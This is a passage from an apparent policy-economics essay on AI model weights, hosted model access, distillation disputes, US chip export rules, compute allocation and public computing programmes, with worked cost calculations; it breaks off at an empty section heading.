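A developer that keeps its weights secret and uses the model only internally has a non-rival good that nobody else can use. It can test the model for longer, or use it for research before competitors have anything comparable. This protection depends on the developer's security. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

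Most leading developers sell access instead. They keep the weights on their own servers, which answer customers' questions over the internet. While the accelerators have spare capacity, the service is a club good, because one customer's use barely affects another's and the operator can turn away people who don't pay. When the accelerators are fully used, the service becomes a private good, and the operator has to slow customers down, ration their use or buy more chips.

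In June 2026, a US government order tested how excludable such a service is. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

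Switching off a hosted model worldwide was thus easy, but excluding only foreigners was too hard to do at short notice. Two weeks later the department let major American companies and government agencies on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the original order to a report that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness also affected models that had been on sale for months.

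The order also raised the legal question of how export law applies when users abroad receive a model's answers but not its weights. Export law developed around things that move from one country to another. With a hosted model, Reddie writes, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology."

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to Fable counts as an export under existing regulations. Users never see the model's weights, design or code, and BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not release it. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that customers can use the answers to train a copy. But the regulations let a company show compiled software to a foreigner in the United States without a licence, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same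 reasoning, the possibility of copying a model from its answers would not make every answer an export.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, although the department has often sent chip companies private letters of this type. A lawsuit challenging the order followed on 23 June.

### Open weights

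No government could have switched off Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, and that users can remove their safeguards by training them further. A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

Published weights are a public good, but the accelerator time needed to run them is still a private good. A student without accelerators can download Kimi K2.6 but can't run it. Cloud companies can host the model for that student, and because they can all get the weights for free, they compete on the price of running it. At full load, the rack in the example above costs about $650 an hour and produces 1.44 billion tokens in that time, or about 45 cents per million tokens. If one host charges $1 per million, another can charge 60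 cents and still cover that cost.

This competition benefits users but makes it harder for the developer to recover the cost of training. Suppose the developer spent $200 million on training and charges $1 per million tokens, of which 55 cents is profit. It has to sell about 360 trillion tokens to recover that cost, while hosts that paid nothing for training undercut it. Model weights raise the same problem of paying for a design that Romer illustrated with a disk drive.

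Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, made the argument more strongly in July 2026. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he said, they discourage investment in leading models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value, and recommended a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

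Ball is right that free weights reduce what a developer can earn from the same model. But developers release weights voluntarily and may profit in other ways, such as by selling a faster hosted version, support or access to a stronger model whose weights they keep private. A chip company gains when people run free models on its chips. Free weights threaten investment most when the free model is nearly as good as one whose developer depends on selling access.

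### Training on a competitor's answers

A hosted service gives customers answers and withholds the model's weights, but a competitor can use those answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. Laboratories often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes of 2026 were about companies that distilled someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

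Suppose each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, or 16 billion in all. A rack running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 could produce that in about 11 hours. Claude may be larger and the answers may have been longer, but even a hundred times as many tokens would occupy one rack for less than seven weeks. The accelerator time Anthropic lost was therefore trivial, and the accounts may have paid for it. Anthropic also still had Claude, which worked as well as before. But it risked losing competitive value, because customers who can get similar answers elsewhere have less reason to pay for Claude.

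Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and its figures count exchanges, not how much the other companies' models learned. Sixteen million good answers could help a lot with a skill such as programming, but they could not replace the trillions of words and the accelerators needed to train a large model in the first place. A company that distils therefore still has to pay for most of its own training run, although it may save a good deal of research and data collection.

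Distillation makes hosted models less excludable, and a provider cannot entirely prevent it while selling the model's answers to the public. The provider can check who its customers are, limit how much each may use, and close suspicious accounts, though these measures also burden honest customers who look unusual. If a competitor uses distillation to train its own model and then releases the weights, no one can withdraw what that model learned.

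Some American officials suggested retaliating for the alleged distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, Lawfare reported. The Tech Policy Press article also opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models do.

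Such a ban would probably hurt American users more than the developers it was meant to punish. Officials could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model, but the weights would still be available everywhere else, and the developer was giving them away anyway. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of their models once they publish them.

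### The American control on model weights

The United States once had an export control specifically on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025, added it to the export-control list as item 4E091. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size would cost about $200 million.

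Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains how the control would have worked. Anyone sending the weights to any other country needed a licence. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. BIS would normally refuse licences to everyone else. The control also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, so a foreign company could not avoid it just by training at home.

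BIS left open weights alone. A company could also make small changes to an open model and keep the result closed without coming under the control. The new closed model counted only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the extra training x would have to satisfy:

x > 0.25 × (1.2 × 10²⁶ + x), so x > 4 × 10²⁵

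The rule put no new restrictions on hosted services either. A customer in Brazil could have used an American model over the internet, but BIS would normally have refused to let a Brazilian company obtain the model file. BIS was trying to keep the easily copied file at home while still letting people abroad benefit from the model.

Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and tell enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's auditor whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted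 Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

BIS never enforced its control on model weights. It refused no licences and caught no smugglers, so there is no record of whether the control kept any weights in the country. The history therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the government tried to control a non-rival good, failed, and fell back on a rival one.

The administration said it objected to the Diffusion Rule as a whole because it would have stifled American innovation. Much of the industry's anger was about the limits on how many chips each country could buy. BIS announced the November rule as a measure on chips and servers and did not mention weights. The government had not given up on controlling models, since five months earlier the Commerce Department had blocked the use of two of them worldwide.

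The repeal suggests that officials gave priority to controls on compute. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips while removing most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Officials may have thought that developers would guard model weights anyway because they are so expensive, or that a control on weights would face a challenge in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech regardless.

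The control might also have weakened on its own. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about twice what developers had used to train the most advanced models of January 2025, so at first the control covered no existing models. More models would have crossed the threshold as training runs grew, but BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Any laboratory, including a Chinese one, could have raised that limit by publishing a better open model, which could have exempted American companies' closed weights from the control.

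## How scarce chips and computing time are allocated

Giving an accelerator-hour to one user means denying it to another. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost, and it exists even when the user pays nothing. If a laboratory runs an experiment for a week on 1,000 H100s it owns, it uses 168,000 accelerator-hours that it could have rented out for about $460,000 at the mid-October price.

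Someone has to keep deciding who gets to use accelerators first, whereas a laboratory that publishes an algorithm can go on using it as much as before.

### Ways of choosing

| Method | Who gets the time | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The highest bidder | Rich companies with profitable uses | Ignores benefits to people who don't pay |
| Long contract | Whoever commits for a year or more | Large customers with steady needs | Holders may keep hours they hardly need |
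| Seller's discretion | Whomever the seller picks | Established or strategically useful customers | Outsiders can't check the reasons |
| Queue | Whoever asks first | People who can afford to wait | Urgent work waits behind trivial work |
| Peer review | Whoever convinces a panel | Researchers with a track record | Slow, and often hard on unusual ideas |
| Government priority | Whoever the law puts first | Domestic or politically favoured users | Officials may misjudge, and companies lobby them |

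Most suppliers combine several of these methods. A cloud company may sell most of its capacity on long contracts, rent out the rest by the hour, and make customers wait when none is left.

High prices lead customers to drop experiments they don't value much, and the revenue helps pay for more chips. But how much a customer will pay depends on its wealth as well as on how useful its work is. The World Bank's *Compute* cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, an amount few universities could afford. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space.

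Long contracts shut out some customers who could afford the hourly rate. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, a one-year contract for 1,000 H100s committed the customer to paying $20.6 million. A research group that needed them for a month would have paid only $1.7 million at the same rate, but on-demand capacity had sold out. Suppliers have good reason to prefer one-year contracts, because they can borrow against them to buy more chips.

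### How Nvidia divides its supply

When a seller charges less than the market would bear, buyers want more than it has, so it has to choose among them. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, closely monitored how the company divided its chips among cloud providers. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and to avoid sending chips to customers whose data centres weren't ready. This reduces waste, since computing time is lost while a chip sits unused, but it also favours companies that already have buildings and electricity.

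Nvidia has not published a formula for allocating its chips, and its accounts give only a rough picture of who gets them. In August 2025 it told investors that large cloud companies brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Two direct customers accounted for 39% of its total revenue that quarter. But direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others, so it isn't clear from this figure who ended up with the chips.

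Nvidia probably has commercial reasons for not selling its chips to the highest bidder. In an auction, the richest cloud companies might buy most of the chips, and several of them design their own accelerators. Supplying smaller cloud companies as well gives Nvidia a wider range of customers. It has also invested in some of these smaller companies, including CoreWeave, so it can profit from their growth as well as from chip sales. A company that gets fewer chips than it ordered can't easily tell whether Nvidia had doubts about its data centre or preferred a competitor.

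### Research, training and paying users

AI developers face the same choice internally. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 70% of its computing budget, and the other $2 billion on running models for users.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that senior executives split the accelerators between research and products, and that the heads of research then divide the research share among projects. Using accelerators to serve paying customers earns money the same day, while using them for research may earn nothing or may improve every model the company sells afterwards. Nobody can compare the two precisely, so a team's influence presumably matters a lot.

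Safety research competes for the same computing time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, for four years of work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The promise did not cover capacity that OpenAI secured later, so if the company's total capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

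### The January 2026 rule on exports to China

A government can also put its own country's users first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced accelerators to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, both qualify, but Nvidia's B200 far exceeds the TPP limit.

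The exporter must certify that filling the Chinese order will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. The rule covers orders for all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not ship H200s to China if doing so held up American orders for B200s. The exporter must also certify that the order will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

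Both promises are hard to check. The test for delay allows for "normal lead times", which may be many months during a shortage. An American customer who waits that long does not count as delayed under the rule, even if the Chinese order contributed to the wait. High-bandwidth memory is also a bottleneck, but the promise about diverted capacity covers only chip factories. The memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for roughly 75,000 B200s.

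The rule also caps exports in proportion to American sales. For each product:

total exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total shipped to customers in the United States

The rule's binding text measures both totals in TPP, while its introduction refers to shipments. For a single product, both measures give the same limit because every unit has the same TPP. If American customers have received 1 million H200s, or 15.8 billion TPP, the exporter may send China and Macau up to 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 chips. The 50% cap therefore limits China and Macau to at most a third of the combined 1.5 million chips. If the exporter has already sent them 400,000, it may send 100,000 more, plus one for every two further sales in the United States.

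The American total counts sales since the product's first commercial shipment. Suppose American customers bought 1 million H200s in two years and then switched to newer chips. In the third year, the exporter could send 500,000 H200s to China without selling any at home. The cap therefore doesn't reserve a share of current production for American buyers, who have to rely on the promises about delay and diversion. The cap does rule out licences under this policy for a chip made only for China, because such a chip has no American sales to count.

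The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The rule kept BIS's presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample. The government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

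### The same rule for an algorithm

Suppose the government applied these conditions to a training method. The owner would have to certify that sending it to a company in Beijing would not delay any American user, which would always be true. If a million Americans had downloaded the code, the cap would allow 500,000 downloads in China. But the first Chinese user could copy it for everyone else, so even a cap of one download would have the same effect as no cap. The government could only choose between trying to keep the method from China altogether and letting it spread.

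In the H200 rule, BIS set a percentage for chips but not for model weights. If a Chinese cloud provider rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on them to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

### What reached China

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

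ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries by August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. It then stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress gave no reason and said there were no current plans to ship more.

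By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

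If 600,000 H200s sit idle for a month, neither American nor Chinese users get their 432 million accelerator-hours, which would be enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule that puts American orders first cannot prevent this waste, because it governs only what the exporter may ship, and the importing country can still refuse the chips.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain because the figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 H200s. The stockpile may include chips from earlier quarters, chips from other sellers, or chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as revenue. If BIS counts all 600,000 as exports to China, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s for those exports to fit under the cap.

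Chinese companies also turned to weaker chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards also use factory capacity, but a seller that needs no licence doesn't have to certify that American orders come first.

### Giving American buyers first refusal

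Some members of Congress wanted a stronger guarantee. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which senators from both parties introduced that November, would require sellers to offer data-centre chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". The seller would have to announce the chips publicly and wait at least 15 business days for requests. An American buyer who asked for any of them would then have another 15 business days to take material steps towards the purchase. The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not reasonably foresee that the export would cause one in the next 12 months.

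Under the H200 rule, the exporter reports whether American customers are waiting. The bill would let those customers come forward themselves. During a shortage this would work almost like an export ban, because some American buyer would nearly always take the chips. If chips were plentiful, few would come forward, and most exports could go ahead.

The bill would let the seller choose among American buyers, and it explicitly gives officials no new power to pick one over another. A university and Microsoft would both have priority over a Chinese company, but Nvidia could still choose Microsoft over the university.

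The Brookings commentary *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that Chinese buyers would offer less for chips that an American could claim at the last minute, and that foreign competitors would learn about pending deals from the public notices. It also calls the definition of a backlog ambiguous. This is a problem because a fault at TSMC could create a backlog that Nvidia could not have expected. Lower Chinese offers would matter less during a shortage, when Nvidia could sell the same chips in the United States.

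Brookings adds that American companies were short of electricity more than chips, and quotes Amazon and Microsoft executives to that effect. If so, first refusal would do little harm or good, because a company that can't power more chips has no reason to claim them. The sharp rise in chip rents the following year doesn't show whether chips or electricity were scarcer, because the rent for a chip also covers its electricity and the building that houses it.

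The Senate had already passed a version of the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for an advocacy group that supported the measure. White House adviser David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin Gump. The House left the measure out of its version of the bill, and the final bill omitted it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

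Congress now seems to prefer a ban. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three other export-control bills to this year's defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, even if no American customer wanted them. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of early December.

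### Public computing programmes

Universities can rarely outbid technology companies for accelerators, so some governments give researchers computing time or sell it to them cheaply. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes several such programmes. The best known in the United States is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 5,000 H100s. At the chip speed used in the earlier calculations, the number of H100s would be closer to 3,800.

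The European Union shares supercomputers among its member states through EuroHPC, a programme with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Nine new supercomputers planned under its AI Factories initiative would triple the programme's AI capacity. India mainly subsidises the price of computing time. Its government said in 2025 that private data centres had committed about 38,000 accelerators, which approved users could rent for around ₹65 an hour.

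| | NAIRR pilot (US) | EuroHPC (EU) | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 5,000 H100 equivalents | Shared supercomputers, with nine more planned | About 38,000 accelerators |
| Cost to users | Free | Free for researchers | Less than $1 an hour |
| Main users | Researchers, teachers, non-profits, some small businesses | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Researchers, students, start-ups |
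| Selection | Review of proposals | Quick checks for small requests, expert review for large ones | Approval of users, with a competition for large blocks |

EuroHPC tries to review requests for computing time more closely the larger they are. Under its 2025 rules for AI companies, a newcomer could get up to 5,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run seven chips for a month, on a first-come, first-served basis. A more experienced company could get up to 50,000 hours after a quick check, and only larger requests went to outside experts. Fully reviewing every small request would waste the reviewers' time, but granting large requests in order of arrival could let a few weak projects fill the machines.

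Every programme also has to choose between many small awards and a few big ones. NAIRR's 5,000 H100 equivalents would supply 44 million accelerator-hours if they ran all year. That would give a thousand projects five chips each for the year, but a single project using all of them would still fall well short of the 70 million hours needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Small awards can still be useful, since by Barnett's estimate eight H100s or fewer were enough to develop about half of the training improvements on his list.

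When India invited companies to build an Indian language model, it received 67 proposals in the first round. The first winner, a start-up called Sarvam, got 4,096 H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million accelerator-hours. The other applicants could not use those hours, although they could all use the model if Sarvam published its weights.

### Whether public compute only moves chips around

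The case for public compute depends on what researchers do with it. Nagar and Eaves argue that universities and non-profits produce public goods, such as scientific knowledge, and cannot charge everyone who benefits. These institutions therefore bid less for accelerator time than their work is worth to society. A company that expects to earn $6 from an hour can outbid a university whose published results from that hour would be worth $10 to other people.

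One objection to subsidies is that they don't create chips. While supply is fixed, each hour given to a university is taken from another user. In the earlier auction example, 150 users bid for 100 accelerators and the price settled at about $5 an hour. Suppose the government gives ten of the accelerators to the ten lowest bidders, who are researchers and could pay between 10 cents and $1 an hour. The price of the other 90 rises to about $6. The ten customers who drop out would have paid up to $55.50 an hour in total, compared with $5.50 for the researchers.

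The subsidy therefore makes society worse off unless the research benefits other people by at least $50, or $5 for each accelerator-hour. A published result could easily meet that threshold if fifty laboratories used it and each gained 10 cents for every accelerator-hour used to produce it, but a failed experiment or an unread paper would not. The remaining 90 customers also pay about $1 more each per hour, so chip owners gain about $90 an hour from a programme meant for researchers.

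The objection is weaker when the programme uses computing hours that would otherwise go unused. Cloud companies that donate credits to NAIRR could honour them at night, with little effect on their paying customers. A government that rents chips when demand is weak, as it was starting to be for small clusters in late 2026, also displaces fewer users. Over several years, public orders may lead manufacturers to build more chips. Governments that want chips in their own country must also pay for buildings and power, but the World Bank points out that computing time is easy to trade across borders, so a small country can rent it abroad.

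Subsidies for start-ups are harder to justify, though both the European and Indian programmes provide them. Nagar and Eaves note that American start-ups may be able to raise money from private investors instead. The public-goods argument also hardly applies to a start-up that keeps its results secret, because it produces little that others can use. EuroHPC partly deals with this by requiring companies that use its shared supercomputers to publish their results.

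## The argument for governing AI through compute, premise by premise

Export rules, cloud rules and public computing programmes all influence AI by controlling who gets accelerators, which researchers call compute governance. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer resources towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules against reckless ones. Their case comes down to five premises:

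1. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of compute.
2. Compute is rival, so the amounts that different parties hold add up to a total, and a government can cap each party's share.
3. Suppliers and governments can exclude people from compute at an acceptable cost.
4. Outsiders can detect compute and count it.
5. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control.

Compute, they conclude, is a good point at which to intervene in AI.

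A cap on compute is meaningful because compute is rival. If one laboratory holds 60,000 of a country's 100,000 accelerators, everyone else has 40,000 between them. A rule that limits the laboratory to 30,000 frees 30,000 for others. A training method can't be divided up this way, because a million users can each have all of it.

But rivalry and excludability support only part of the argument. Office chairs are also rival and excludable, and every laboratory needs them, but rationing them would not slow AI down. The argument also depends on advanced AI needing a lot of compute, which is a fact about how current systems learn. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Computing power per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers must have bought far more chips.

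Electricity is a closer comparison than chairs because it is rival, excludable, easy to meter and essential to AI. But many companies supply it and nearly everyone uses it, so a government could hardly ration it just to control AI. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories and have few users outside AI. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Officials can therefore control them without restricting phones and laptops.

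The three uses of compute governance also depend on different premises. A register of large clusters requires only that officials can find and count the chips. Moving computing time from one project to another works because the time is rival. Cutting off a developer that breaks the rules requires that someone be able to deny it access to compute.

### How compute compares with the other inputs

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on four properties:

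| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The table has no row for rivalry, although the paper describes compute as rival and data, algorithms and trained models as non-rival.

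Only algorithms score low on excludability. Data and trained models score medium, and these scores seem more accurate than the paper's introduction, which says all three are "inherently difficult to control". The claim that the alternatives are harder to control is therefore strong for published methods and open weights, but much weaker for models whose developers keep the weights secret. Trained models also score as high as compute on concentration, so a government that wanted to regulate the best models could start with the few companies that make them.

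Compute scores high on detectability because large clusters take up a lot of space and power. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot the building that houses them, although an owner could hide the machines underground or inside a factory. Satellite images also don't show whether the machines are training a language model or forecasting the weather, so a regulator needs the operator's records to find out.

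The case for compute rests on a comparison with data and algorithms, so even if compute met every criterion, governing it would not be sufficient. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI as well. They think rules on use are not enough either, because a copy of a finished model can run on a few chips that no inspector will find, whereas training a leading model takes a large data centre for weeks.

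### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Both are physical, expensive to produce, and useful for peaceful and dangerous purposes. Inspectors keep records of who mines uranium, who enriches it and where it goes, and similar records could cover chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips would be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 companies make each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

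Nuclear inspectors also calculate a country's breakout time, the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A regulator can similarly calculate how long a cluster would need to complete a training run of a given size. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s need 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

But compute differs from uranium in several ways. Chips don't emit the radiation that helps inspectors detect uranium at a border. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because processing data doesn't use it up. Finally, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics. A nuclear breakout time calculated ten years ago therefore needs little correction except for new centrifuges.

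Model weights are the biggest difference. A country that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, but somebody who downloads a model's weights can skip the training run, the step that most resembles enrichment. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that developers should guard their weights before the weights become widely available. So by their own analogy, compute controls depend partly on how well companies exclude others from model weights, a non-rival good.

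### Cheaper training and its two effects

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed limit on compute gradually allows increasingly capable models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects: an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where anyone with a given budget can build a better model.

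They write performance, p, as a function of the money invested, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. A limit on spending therefore weakens as either improves, while a limit on FLOP weakens only as methods improve. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

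Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After t years it is:

10²⁶ ÷ 3^t

This reaches 10²⁵ when 3^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. A run that took 70 million accelerator-hours would then take 7 million, and its cost at the mid-October price would fall from $190 million to $19 million. A company with 758 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November rule, could finish it in just over a year.

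The laboratory that used 10²⁶ FLOP at the start can also use the better methods. If it uses the same amount of compute again 2.1 years later, it gets a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Its lead over a competitor with a tenth of the compute is as large as before, provided both know the methods. The lead grows if the laboratory also buys more chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, which would multiply the laboratory's training compute by about 18 in 2.1 years.

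A limit on compute can keep a competitor behind the leader for as long as extra compute improves models, but it only delays the competitor's access to any particular capability. In the example, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP gets the capability 2.1 years late.

The value of this delay depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who could use the delay to prepare defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The delay may help less in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage over defenders. If a model is good enough to help someone build a pathogen, a better model elsewhere may not offer much protection.

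The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute would barely improve accuracy.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The threefold rate comes mainly from studies of pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise says models become three times cheaper to develop each year.

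Newer estimates range much more widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to some levels. Some of these models may have been trained on the outputs of models that used more compute, in which case the estimate is too high for a developer that has no bigger model to learn from.

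Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold per year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
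|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public data and methods | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Cost of developing a model | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Catching up, including later training | 16× | 10 months |
| The same work, weighted average | Catching up, including later training | 60× | 7 months |

The rate of catching up is the most relevant one for a government trying to keep a capability from a competitor. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, the 2.1-year delay shrinks to nine months. It would be 3.3 years at 2-fold and five months at 200-fold, which is too wide a range to plan around a single figure.

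Both sources of progress that Patel and Han measured are non-rival. In Romer's terms, a cap on chips fixes X, the rival input, while A, the ideas, keeps growing. But developers may not benefit equally from the improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many methods help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method multiplies the efficiency of a 10²⁰ FLOP run by 1.1 and that of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by four. A developer with little compute could learn such a method and still gain little from it.

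### The acceleration of 2026

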